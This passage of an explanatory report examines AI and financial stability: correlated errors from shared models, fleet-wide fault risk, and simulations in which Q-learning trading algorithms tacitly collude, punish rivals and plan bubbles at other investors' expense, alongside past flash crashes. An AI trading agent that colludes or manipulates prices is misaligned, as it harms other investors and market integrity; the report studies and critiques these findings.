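| 1 | 1.00 *s* | 1.00 *s* |
| 10 | 0.32 *s* | 0.61 *s* |
| 100 | 0.10 *s* | 0.55 *s* |
| 1,000 | 0.03 *s* | 0.55 *s* |

If *s* is 4 percentage points, the average of 100 estimates with unrelated errors is typically off by 0.4 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is off by about 2.2 points, which is about as accurate as averaging only three independent estimates. When errors are unrelated, some lenders refuse good building firms and others lend to bad ones, so total credit comes out roughly right, but a shared error leads the whole industry to lend too much or too little.

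Sharing a model also makes firms more likely to fail at the same time. If 100 lenders each use their own model, and each model has an independent 1% chance per year of a fault bad enough to ruin its lender, an average of one lender will fail each year. The chance that five or more fail in the same year is about 0.3%, and the chance that all of them fail is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. If the 100 lenders instead share one model with a 1% chance per year of such a fault, the average is still one failure a year, but the chance that all 100 fail together in a given year rises to 1%.

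The second group will usually have the better record. A supervisor who watched it for 20 years would have an 82% chance of seeing no failures. The first group would have had about 20 failures in that time, and the others in the group could have taken each one as a warning.

According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each firm and still leave society worse off than if the firms had used noisier, independent judgements.

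### How firms end up with similar models

Firms come to rely on the same model most directly by buying the same product. Many American lenders share Upstart's models, for example, and according to Wraight's article on the 2026 British survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of high-materiality AI systems. Many products are also built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that firms adapt to their own tasks. Two banks that buy loan-processing tools from different vendors could therefore still depend on the same foundation model.

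The Bank of England pointed out in April 2025 that firms building their own models can still rent computing from the same cloud companies and buy training data from the same aggregators. They may also settle on similar designs because those designs work. The Bank expected the high cost of the most powerful models to concentrate supply, and the wide availability of open-source models to work against this. But open-source models can also spread errors if hundreds of firms download the same flawed component. The FSB reported in October 2025 that competition in hardware had increased, but that global technology companies controlled more parts of the AI supply chain.

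When many firms share a cloud supplier, the main risk is that they stop working at the same time, rather than that they misjudge borrowers in the same way. In July 2024 a flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike interrupted banking and payment services around the world. The Bank of England warned that an outage of a widely used AI model could likewise leave many firms unable to make urgent payments, especially if they could not switch suppliers quickly. A security flaw in a common model would also give attackers the same way into many firms.

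Rival foundation models can resemble each other because developers train them in similar ways. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of AI in hiring, notes that most leading models learn from large public sources such as Common Crawl, a vast collection of web pages. It also cites research in which training models on people's preferences made their outputs much more alike. Trading firms may then adapt these models using the same financial texts. *Agentic Trading* (2026) suggests that the resulting agents could hit their loss limits together and all sell at once, though it presents this as a plausible risk that researchers have not observed.

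### Different suppliers, similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how more than 350 language models answered multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer attracts people as well as models.

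Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. But random ranking is a poor standard of comparison, because employers with good judgement would also agree about weak applicants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper mainly about hiring, questions whether monoculture makes it more likely that someone will be rejected everywhere.

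In earlier theoretical work, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, two of Kim's co-authors, found that a shared algorithm could help job applicants on average. About as many people get hired, and those with offers have more employers to choose from. This is less reassuring for lending, because an employer with a vacancy will eventually hire someone, while a lender that refuses the plumber doesn't have to lend the $15,000 to anybody else.

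Trading decisions showed the same pattern in an experiment. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 invented market situations. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what remained. The remaining parts were more alike among more capable models, and having the same supplier made no clear difference. With only 21 pairs of models to compare, the study could easily have missed a modest supplier effect, and Kim and colleagues did find one in their much larger sample.

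The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021. Ross and colleagues calculated that averaging over any number of such models could not reduce it below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 in the formula above. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a case from a prediction market where ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, which corresponds to a higher correlation of about 0.7.

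Agreement among AI traders can also make prices more accurate when the information they share is good. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset with a mix of AI traders and traders who bought and sold at random. When the AI traders received a reasonably accurate signal of the asset's value, the price followed that value more closely as their share of the market rose. The researchers then showed every AI trader eight comments in each round, all claiming that the signal was 25% to 30% too high. With these comments, the price in a market of only AI traders was five to seven times further from the true value than in a market of only random traders.

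The test was harsh because all the AI traders in a run were copies of one model, they all read the same false comments, and the comments told them to trade on the lower figure. Ross and colleagues did not test people under the same conditions, so the experiment can't show whether human traders would have resisted the false comments better.

### From a shared mistake to a credit crunch

In the Bank of England's scenario, many lenders use the same open-source component or data library, which contains an unnoticed error. They all underestimate a certain risk and lend too much and too cheaply. The resulting losses hit several important banks at once. Those banks then cut lending, or people lose confidence in the wider financial system.

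Suppose a lender has made 10,000 of the $10,000 loans used in the earlier example, worth $100 million in total, because its model estimates the borrowers' default risk at 8%. It expects a profit of $2.24 million, but the true risk turns out to be 20%, so it loses $6.4 million. If it started with $8 million of its own capital and must hold $8 for every $100 it lends, the remaining $1.6 million can support only $20 million of loans. Customers can go elsewhere if this happens to one lender, but if it happens to most lenders in the same year, sound borrowers can't get loans either, and some of them default as a result.

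A shared error can also stay hidden while lending is growing. A borrower who can't repay one lender can pay off that loan with a new one from another lender whose model makes the same mistake. The first loan is then recorded as repaid, and lenders that train new models on those records wrongly conclude that borrowers like her are safe. The process can reverse after the losses, when lenders retrain on the same bad years and turn away the same people.

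The Bank compares its scenario with the 2008 crisis, when collective mispricing of risk helped to inflate a debt bubble. American banks had bundled thousands of mortgages and sold investors slices of the repayments. The safest slices lost money only if unusually many borrowers defaulted, so their value depended on how likely borrowers were to default together. Rating agencies estimated that likelihood with similar models. Many banks and investors relied on the agencies' ratings or used a standard formula, the Gaussian copula, that reduced the relationship between defaults to a few correlation figures.

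Suppose a bundle has 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and an investor buys a slice that loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 50 million. But if there is a 10% chance of a housing slump, and each mortgage has a 32% chance of default in a slump and a 2% chance otherwise, the slice has about a 10% chance of a loss, even though the average risk on each mortgage is still 5%. The models used before 2008 generally gave too little weight to a nationwide fall in house prices, and firms that shared this assumption had bought the same kinds of slices.

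Shared models were only one cause of the crisis. The sellers of the slices paid the agencies for their ratings, and many banks had borrowed too much to survive large losses. The copula formula was short and public, so any bank could have questioned its assumptions. Making a model understandable therefore does not by itself stop firms from all making the same mistake with it.

### A risk that more agents cannot dilute

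Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, extend this reasoning to AI agents. They work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, though the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They consider a fleet of agents that run on one foundation model, such as payment agents at many different banks. The harm that agent *k* does is

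*L*ₖ = *a*ₖ*J* + *ξ*ₖ,

where *J* is the harm from a shared fault, such as a bad model update, *a*ₖ is the agent's exposure to that fault, and *ξ*ₖ is harm from the agent's own separate mistakes. *J* is zero unless the fault occurs.

They measure risk by expected shortfall, which is the average harm in the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. Let the shared fault have probability *p* and size *M*, let *μ* be the average harm from separate mistakes, let *w* be the fraction of cases that count as worst, and set the average exposure to 1. Nagaraj and Lee prove that as the fleet grows,

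expected shortfall per agent → *Mp*/*w* + *μ*,

while the ordinary expected harm is only *Mp* + *μ*. The separate mistakes average out, but the shared fault doesn't, however many agents there are.

In the paper's illustration, a shared fault occurs in 3% of cases (*p*) and adds 1 (*M*) to the harm, which otherwise averages 0.15 (*μ*). Three of the worst five cases in every hundred (*w* = 5%) therefore involve the fault, which adds 0.6 to the average harm in those five and brings it to at least 0.75. The expected harm across all cases is 0.18. Without a shared fault, both averages would be 0.15 in a very large fleet. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave an average of 0.752 for the worst 5% of cases.

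The proof assumes that the agents' average exposure stays above zero as the fleet grows, that their separate mistakes are independent and not too variable, and that the fault is no more common than the worst cases (*p* ≤ *w*). The floor follows almost directly from the assumption that every agent is exposed to the same fault, much as it does in older credit models with a recession in place of the fault. The theorem therefore describes what a shared fault would do but provides no evidence about how likely one is. Nagaraj and Lee call all their numbers illustrative and say the main unsolved problem is estimating the real ones, since a fleet's whole history might contain one such fault or none.

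Faults can also spread from agent to agent through shared tools or passwords. If each affected agent passes the fault to fewer than one other on average, the outbreak stays small. At an average of 1.2, it can reach about 31% of the fleet, and at 2, about 80%. Agents can also mislead each other through ordinary messages. A bank might count only the spread through technical links, find an average of 0.8, and conclude that it is safe, when persuasive messages add another 0.4 and bring the total to 1.2. These figures assume that the network is random and that an agent misled by a message can pass the fault on by either route.

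Nagaraj and Lee's most surprising result is that agents can start to move together under stress even when each runs a different model. Suppose each agent gives a weight *λ* to what the others are doing, so that its harm includes *λ* times their average harm. A constant *λ* multiplies the floor by 1/(1 − *λ*), or 2.5 when *λ* is 0.6, but creates no floor where there was no shared fault. If *λ* instead rises from 0.1 in calm periods to 0.6 under stress, the agents start to move together. In the illustration, the expected shortfall is then 0.29, compared with an expected harm of 0.17. Diversifying suppliers would not remove this risk. But nobody has yet tested whether AI agents defer to each other more under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee present that assumption as a conjecture.

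### Similar forecasts and similar ways of seeing a market

Comparing firms' forecasts on ordinary days could miss a similarity that matters in a crisis. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, divide a trading model into two steps. The model first turns market data into a set of features, called a representation, and then weights those features to forecast returns. Two funds whose models extract the same features could weight them differently and disagree on most days. But if those features don't capture strain in overnight lending between banks, for example, both models will miss a crisis that begins there. Other funds might make similar forecasts this month for different reasons, then diverge when conditions change.

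Qiu and Han measure the distance between two models' representations and, separately, the distance between their forecasts. They show that

forecast distance ≤ *C*₁ × (difference in weights) + *C*₂ × (representation distance),

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants. Similar representations therefore limit how far two forecasts can differ, but a large difference in weights still leaves plenty of room for disagreement. The inequality also concerns an average over many market conditions, so it doesn't prove that disagreement collapses in a crisis.

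Qiu and Han hypothesize that similar representations will produce smooth price trends, which make risk look low and encourage traders to build up large positions. They expect instability to rise sharply once representations pass a certain level of similarity, well before they become identical. They also expect blind spots to persist when a foundation model changes, because all the traders that depend on it change with it.

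Their proposed test would compare how two simulated groups of traders respond to a calm period and then a series of shocks. Forecasts would be equally varied in both groups, but traders would have similar representations in one group and different ones in the other. The April 2026 draft describes this experiment in detail but reports no simulation results. At one point it refers to the "finding" that there is a critical level of similarity, but this is still one of its hypotheses.

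### Why the same model may not act in the same way

An owner's instructions can affect an AI agent's decisions more than the underlying model does. A pension fund might tell an agent to hold government bonds for 20 years, while a hedge fund tells an identical agent to sell after a 3% loss. When prices fall, only the hedge fund's agent has a reason to sell. Similarly, a lender with cheap funding can accept a borrower whom another lender must refuse. Research cited in *Monoculture Robust Learning* has also found that models trained on different data can disagree about individuals even if they are equally accurate overall.

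AI systems may also be less likely than people to follow a crowd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models to repeat a classic experiment in which each investor receives a private clue and sees what earlier investors did. According to a summary by Nagaraj and Lee (Lee worked on both papers), the models followed their own clue in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals. The models abandoned their clue to follow the others in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals.

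Telling the agents to maximise profit made them follow the crowd more often when doing so was profitable, and sometimes when it wasn't. The experiment also gave each agent a different private clue, whereas in a real market a thousand agents might read the same company report and independently decide to sell. Trades can therefore be highly correlated even if agents rarely copy each other.

Other experiments had different findings. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) contrasts Hansen and Lee's results with a study in which models copied analysts' ratings included in their instructions. *Ex Machina* simulates investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund before others do. Investors using simple trial-and-error learning coordinated and withdrew too early, which made the fund more fragile. Language models held more varied beliefs, which weakened their coordination. Trading agents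 might also learn to exploit or cooperate with each other, but that is a separate issue from using the same model.

Human lenders also tend to make the same mistakes. They read the same economic forecasts, use the same credit bureaus and move between the same employers, and before 2008 many of them made the same bad bet. AI should therefore be compared with these lenders, not with a hundred lenders who think independently. A better model could reduce the total error even if it made lenders more alike. Suppose AI halves the typical lender's error, *s*, but doubles the correlation between lenders' errors from 0.3 to 0.6. With many lenders, the error averaged across them would fall from 0.55 *s* to 0.39 *s*. The industry would be more accurate in most years, though the risk from a rare fault that hits every lender at once might still be greater than before.

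### Measuring how alike working systems are

None of the laboratory studies tested the systems that firms actually use, with the firms' own instructions, data and limits. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* lists two suitable measures for trading. One is the correlation between different agents' holdings. The other, the Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure, compares the share of traders buying a stock with the share expected if they had decided independently. The survey found no study that had applied either measure to live trading by AI agents.

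A supervisor could send the same past loan applications to every large lender's working system and compare the estimated default risks with what later happened. The loans would have to be too recent to be in the models' training data. The supervisor would also have to compare average estimates with default rates for groups of similar borrowers. If it compared each estimate with whether that one borrower defaulted, a single unlucky borrower would count as an error for every lender, and the lenders' errors would look more correlated than they are. Running the same test on human underwriters and old scorecards would show whether AI had made lenders more alike.

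A second set of applications, altered to resemble those filed in a recession, could reveal similarities that ordinary ones don't. Nagaraj and Lee suggest a similar test for trading agents, which would repeat the herding experiment with less time to decide or with conflicting clues. A large rise in deference would support their conjecture, and no rise would count against it.

If fifty funds sell on the same afternoon, market data alone can't show whether they share a model, reacted to the same news or followed each other. Updates to foundation models offer a way to separate these explanations. If a supplier changes its model and the firms that use it then begin to trade or lend differently, while similar firms with other suppliers do not, the shared model is the likely reason. To make this comparison, a supervisor would need to know which models and versions each firm uses, including models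 built into other vendors' products.

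## Can AI traders destabilise a market without being told to?

In simulations, AI traders can destabilise a market without being told to. Traders given no goal except profit have learned to stop competing with each other, to push a price up and then sell together, and to pull their money out of a sound fund. They did this without exchanging messages. Nobody has yet shown the same behaviour in a live financial market, and the simulated markets are much simpler than real ones.

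AI traders can destabilise a market even if they don't share a faulty model. Each trader's profit depends on what the others do, so an algorithm that learns from its profits also adapts to its rivals.

### How a trading algorithm learns from its profits

Most of these experiments use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table with an entry for every combination of a situation and an action. Each entry estimates the total profit that will follow from taking that action in that situation, with later profits counting for a little less. After each trade, the algorithm updates one entry:

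new *Q*(*s*, *x*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *x*) + *α* × [*π* + *ρ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *x*′)].

Here *s* is the situation, *x* is the action, *π* is the profit just made, and max *Q*(*s*′, *x*′) is the highest entry for the next situation. The discount factor *ρ* reduces the weight of later profits. The forgetting rate *α* sets how much the latest trade counts compared with everything before it.

Suppose an algorithm knows that an asset is underpriced. Its table gives $1,000 for a large order and $980 for a small one, so it places the large order. By bad luck, someone else buys heavily at the same moment for unrelated reasons. The price shoots up, and the algorithm pays too much and loses $400. If the best entry for the next situation is $1,000, *ρ* is 0.95 and *α* is 0.1, the new entry for a large order is

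0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × (−400 + 0.95 × 1,000) = $955.

The small order now looks better, although nothing was wrong with the large one. With an *α* of 0.01, the entry would have fallen only to $995.50, and the algorithm would have kept placing large orders.

To catch such mistakes, the algorithm sometimes picks a random action instead of the one with the highest entry, and does so less often as training goes on.

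### Two traders who stop competing

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which two Q-learning algorithms trade. Each period brings a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. Only the two algorithms know what it is worth. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, such as needing cash. Another group of investors ignores news and buys more when the price is below its usual level. A market maker sees the total orders, but not who placed them, and sets the price.

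The algorithms would earn more if both bought less. Suppose the asset trades at $100 but is worth $112, and every 100 shares they buy raises the price by $1.

| | Shares bought by each | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 | $108 | $1,600 |
| Both hold back | 300 | $106 | $1,800 |
| One cheats | 400 and 300 | $107 | $2,000 and $1,500 |

Cheating pays if it has no consequences, so two traders who can't make an agreement would normally end up in the first row. Dou and colleagues measure how far the algorithms get from there towards the profit of a perfect cartel:

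Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit).

If each trader made $1,750, Δ would be 150/200, or 0.75. The algorithms reached roughly that value when there was little noise trading and many investors ignored news. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

They sustained this by punishing deviations. In a test after training, the researchers forced one algorithm to trade more aggressively for one period. It earned more in that period and its rival earned less. In the next period both traded aggressively, which pushed the price against them and cut both their profits. With the table's numbers, an algorithm that deviates gains $200 once but loses $200 in each round of punishment, so after two rounds it is $200 worse off than if it had not deviated.

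The researchers also disturbed the price directly. The algorithms ignored a very small disturbance but reacted with about the same strength to three larger ones of different sizes, as if the price had crossed a threshold. When the researchers removed the previous period's price from the algorithms' inputs, the extra profit disappeared.

The algorithms can punish cheating without recognising it. Early in training both trade at random, and large orders do best against a random rival. Once they begin to rely on their tables, both place large orders, which move the price a long way and lead to poor profits. The entries for the situation "after a big price move" therefore settle at low values. Placing a large order after a small price move leads to that situation, so the entry for that action gradually falls too. When it drops below the entry for a small order, both algorithms switch to small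 orders, and the better profits reinforce the change. After a big price move, large orders still have the highest entry, which produces the punishment.

### When bad luck has the same effect as a cartel

Punishment stops working when noise traders place very large orders, because an algorithm can then infer little from the price about what its rival did. In simulations with a lot of noise, an algorithm didn't react when its rival deviated. Both algorithms still made more than the competitive profit.

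The cause was the kind of error in the $955 example. Large orders lose the most when noise trading goes against them, so their entries fall the most. The algorithm then avoids large orders, so it rarely corrects entries that are low only because of bad luck. Entries raised by good luck do get corrected, because the algorithm keeps using an action that looks good until its entry returns to a realistic level. Over time both algorithms stop placing large orders and trade as cautiously as members of a cartel would.

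Dou and colleagues call the punishment mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the learning error "artificial stupidity". The extra profit was highest when noise was low or high, and lower in between. When few investors ignored news, the market maker relied more on the orders to judge the asset's value. Informed traders then had to trade cautiously to avoid giving away what they knew, so prices revealed too little for punishment to work and only the learning error appeared.

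A lower forgetting rate makes the error less likely, and in the noisy market most of the extra profit disappeared when both algorithms' rates were low enough. Better learning would therefore fix this mechanism, but not the other one, which depends on the algorithms learning well.

Under either mechanism, the market became less liquid (it was harder to trade without moving the price), and prices revealed less about what assets were worth. In the table, competing traders move the price two-thirds of the way to the true value, and colluding traders only halfway. Other investors bear the cost. In the low-noise market, the two algorithms' gains came entirely from investors who ignored news, though by the 10% figure those investors would have lost about nine-tenths as much to competing traders.

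The price in the example moves less than it would under competition, so this market is worse but not unstable. The argument that AI traders can destabilise a market depends on algorithms that can plan.

### Planning a bubble

In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the ECB's 2026 forum in Sintra, Goldstein describes basic Q-learning as reactive, because the algorithm only responds to past outcomes. He has since worked with Dou and Ji to add a planning module, which helps the algorithms anticipate how an action now will change the market later.

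Suppose news raises an asset's value from $100 to $105. The planning algorithms keep buying until the price reaches $110, paying $107 on average. Other investors see the price rising and buy too, pushing it to $120. The algorithms then sell at an average of $114 as the price falls back to $105, making $7 a share at the expense of investors who bought near the top.

According to *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), the scheme needs positive-feedback investors, who buy because the price has risen, and arbitrageurs, who bet against wrong prices but have limited funds. Without the positive-feedback investors, the algorithms would have nobody to sell to at $120. If the arbitrageurs had unlimited money, they would sell at $110 and bring the price back to $105 before a bubble could grow. The scheme also works only if there are only a few informed speculators.

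Cooperating on a bubble is harder than cooperating on small orders. At $120 every algorithm would do best by selling before the others, so the plan is most likely to break down when it is most profitable. And if one algorithm refuses to buy at the start and no bubble forms, the others can do little to punish it. The algorithms overcame both problems with a more complex set of price thresholds. When enough investors chased rising prices, the algorithms repeatedly created bubbles and ended them with a coordinated sale. They could also drive a price too low and profit from the recovery. The simpler, reactive algorithms did not produce this pattern.

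Human traders have long run such schemes, but regulators have usually caught them through evidence of communication or intent, and here there would be neither. However, the scheme depends on trend followers who keep coming back after losing money, and real ones may run out of funds or give up.

### A run on a sound fund

Algorithms can also harm a market by making a mistake that costs them money, as the fund experiment in *Ex Machina* shows.

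Fifty investors each hold one share in a fund, and 30 of them can withdraw early for $1. To pay each one, the fund has to sell $1.25 of assets, because it sells in a hurry, so each withdrawal hurts those who stay. If *W* investors withdraw, each remaining investor gets

2*θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*),

where *θ* measures the strength of the fund's investments. With *θ* at 0.6, staying pays $1.20 if nobody withdraws, exactly $1 if 20 others do, and about $0.79 if all 29 others do. An investor who expects the rest to stay should stay, and one who expects a rush should join it. Below a *θ* of 0.5 everyone should withdraw whatever the others do, and above about 0.77 everyone should stay.

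Q-learning investors handled this game fairly well. They all withdrew when *θ* was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. The researchers then replaced the certain return of 2*θ* on the fund's investments with a return of 2 with probability *θ* and nothing otherwise, which has the same average. A calculating investor who cares only about the average would behave as before. But the Q-learning investors came to withdraw at almost every value of *θ*, including many at which staying was clearly better.

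With *θ* at 0.8 and no withdrawals, staying is worth $1.60 on average. The experiment used a forgetting rate of 0.1, so each default cuts the entry for staying by 10%, and five in a row would take it from $1.60 to about $0.94. The probability of five defaults in a row is 1 in 3,125, but such a streak is very likely over thousands of rounds. The investor then takes the certain $1 and rarely tries staying again. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. The same kind of error made the trading algorithms too cautious, which raised their profits in that market but causes a run in this one.

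The language-model investors, all copies of DeepSeek's now dated R1, barely reacted to the risk of default because they calculated the average payoff. But they had difficulty predicting each other. When *θ* was between 0.5 and 0.77, some expected the others to stay, some expected a rush to withdraw, and some assumed that both were equally likely. As a result, only some of them withdrew, even though all 30 had identical instructions.

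The models were more consistent when each received a slightly different private estimate of *θ*. They all predicted that the others would withdraw below some cut-off, and total withdrawals came close to what theory predicts. Language models also relied mostly on their private clues in Hansen and Lee's herding experiment. The information each agent has may therefore affect stability as much as which model it runs.

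*Ex Machina* infers the models' beliefs from their written reasoning, which can be unreliable, but its record of their withdrawals doesn't depend on that inference. In a question-and-answer piece about the study, Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) calls language models the safer choice for financial stability and Q-learning the more predictable one. That ranking comes from one model playing one game, in which the language models were given the payoff formula in their instructions, while the Q-learning investors had to learn it from their losses.

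### What the Bank of England is worried about

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in a speech that he was concerned that trading algorithms based on neural networks could make markets more brittle (Hall, 2024, *Monsters in the deep?*). He said that algorithms that analyse the flow of orders "could learn behaviour which actively amplifies shocks" (quoted in Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

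*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a November 2026 warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Liquidity matters because markets rely on firms that stand ready to buy when others want to sell. If those firms' agents learn that buying in a falling market tends to lose money, they may all stop buying when buyers are most needed.

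When the full committee warned in November about faster withdrawals, it added that firms and regulators could have less time to respond, Business Quarter reports. It also considered what could happen when many agents respond to similar information. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, had made a related argument in June at the forum for which Goldstein wrote his paper. She warned that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison, and that this might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*).

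These are warnings about what could happen, and the Bank is still gathering evidence. Its Project Logos, run with the BIS Innovation Hub, puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in simulated markets. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that Breeden told lawmakers earlier in the year that the Bank's testing would focus on herding. A test for herding alone could miss the punishment strategies and planned bubbles, which come from agents adapting to each other over many rounds.

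### How far the simulations resemble real trading

Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms carry over to the real world better than experiments on people, because an algorithm has no awareness of being in a laboratory. This is a good point about the algorithm, but the laboratory market still differs from a real one.

Training time is the most obvious difference. Dou and colleagues ran each simulation until the algorithms' strategies stayed the same for a million periods, which took between 20 million and about 50 billion periods. At one trade a second during New York trading hours, that would take from three to more than 8,000 years. A firm trading a thousand times a second could finish the shortest run in a day, but the longest would still take over eight years, and the market would have to stay the same throughout.

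The algorithms also tried each order size at random more than a million times on average. No trading desk would pay for that many random trades with real money. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulator instead, but it would have to guess how its rivals behave, and the algorithm might learn to cooperate with simulated rivals that behave differently from the real ones.

Real trading desks also have limits on losses and positions, and staff who can switch a system off. Such limits could force an algorithm out of a bubble before it makes a profit, but they might not prevent the learning error, since a desk that drops a strategy after one terrible week makes much the same mistake as an algorithm that stops placing large orders.

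Competition should make collusion harder. In the low-noise simulations, adding speculators beyond four reduced the extra profit. An outside firm could also notice that informed traders were holding back, and place the large orders they had given up. Dou and colleagues partly answer this by letting the algorithms choose their own forgetting rates. Both settled on crude, fast-forgetting versions that kept profits high, even though either could have gained by upgrading alone. But the same few algorithms were in the market throughout, and a newcomer with a better model would have no reason to join them in using a crude one.

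Some changes that would make the simulations more realistic could strengthen collusion. Giving the algorithms a longer history of prices raised their profits when noise was low. Collusion also survived when the two algorithms used different forgetting rates, so it doesn't require identical software. Some real markets, such as those for obscure options, may have only a handful of well-informed traders. Dou and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept, which is about right, because it shows that collusion without communication is possible but doesn't estimate how common it is.

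### Evidence from live markets

The closest real-world evidence comes from German petrol stations. Dou and colleagues cite research on them as evidence that pricing algorithms can lead to collusion and higher prices. But petrol stations display their prices, so a rival can see at once who has cut them, whereas traders usually see only a price that many anonymous orders have moved.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has already approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. Dou and colleagues also report that Gary Gensler, when he chaired the SEC, said machines in high-frequency trading were already behaving cooperatively without human input, though his remark was not a measurement. They cite another study which suggests that AI-driven trading strategies profit mainly from retail investors who trade on price patterns.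 This fits their own simulations, but algorithms that compete rather than cooperate could profit from the same investors.

*Ex Machina* mentions the trading firm Jane Street, which India's market regulator barred in 2025 over alleged index manipulation. The case shows how large algorithmic strategies have become. The allegation is against a firm and the strategy it chose to run, so it is not evidence that algorithms manipulate markets without being told to.

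Goldstein says researchers don't even have data on which traders use which algorithms. With that data, a regulator could look at how the traders using algorithms respond to a large price move that no news explains. If they all trade more aggressively in the next period and then ease off, that would fit the punishment strategy, though human traders might react the same way. The learning error would be harder to spot, because it would show up only as a group of well-informed traders placing smaller orders than they profitably could, which looks from the outside like ordinary caution.

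## What did earlier crashes in automated markets show?

Automated trading has contributed to market disruptions that lasted minutes or days but took weeks or months to explain. Four well-documented American episodes each involved a different kind of failure. Most of the programs followed rules written by people, so the episodes are only a partial guide to markets where software learns.

| Episode | Length of the main disruption | Time until a detailed account appeared | What ended it |
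|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative funds, August 2007 | Several days | About six weeks, as a hypothesis | Forced selling probably eased |
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | 36 minutes | Almost five months | Prices steadied after a five-second halt |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | 45 minutes | Over 14 months for official findings | The firm stopped sending orders |
| US Treasury prices, 15 October 2014 | 12 minutes | Nine months, with no single cause | Prices reversed without a halt |

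### August 2007: crowded positions

Quantitative funds choose shares by statistical rules. In 2007 many bought shares their rules favoured and sold others short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. A rise or fall in the whole market has little effect on a fund that does both, so borrowing heavily can seem safe.

Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money, holds $400 million of favoured shares and has sold short $400 million of others. A second fund with the same positions has to close them quickly. Its trades push the favoured shares down 2% and the others up 2%, which costs the first fund $16 million. If the first fund's lender allows only $4 of holdings and $4 of short positions for every $1 of the fund's own money, the fund must now sell $56 million of the shares it holds and buy back $72 million of those it sold short. Those trades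 cause similar losses at a third fund. The overall market index might barely move, so a trading halt triggered by a fall in the index wouldn't help.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, suspected that a number of funds suffered unprecedented losses in the week of 6 August because a large fund or a bank's trading desk had been forced to sell, possibly after a lender demanded more cash. Their first draft is dated 20 September, about six weeks later.

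Khandani and Lo later used transaction records to estimate when the selling took place. Their simulations pointed to a brief burst on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. They also simulated a simple market-making strategy, which earns money by standing ready to buy and sell. It lost heavily that week but made money before and after, which suggested to them that firms using such strategies had pulled out from 8 August, just when the funds needed someone to trade with.

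The explanation fits the evidence well, but it relies on simulated portfolios and doesn't identify the fund that sold first. Hedge funds don't have to publish their losses, so there is no reliable total.

### May 2010: programs reacting to each other

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, with investors already nervous about Europe, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company wanted to protect shares it already owned against a fall. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

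That rule works if high volume means many willing buyers, but volume also rises when fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If 30,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program tries to sell 2,700 in the next. If volume doubles because other programs are trading among themselves, the program tries to sell 5,400, even though no new investor wants to buy.

According to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), the E-mini then fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 buyers' standing orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level, and the exchange's safety system halted trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The disruption had meanwhile spread to individual shares and funds. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40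 levels. Exchanges later cancelled those trades.

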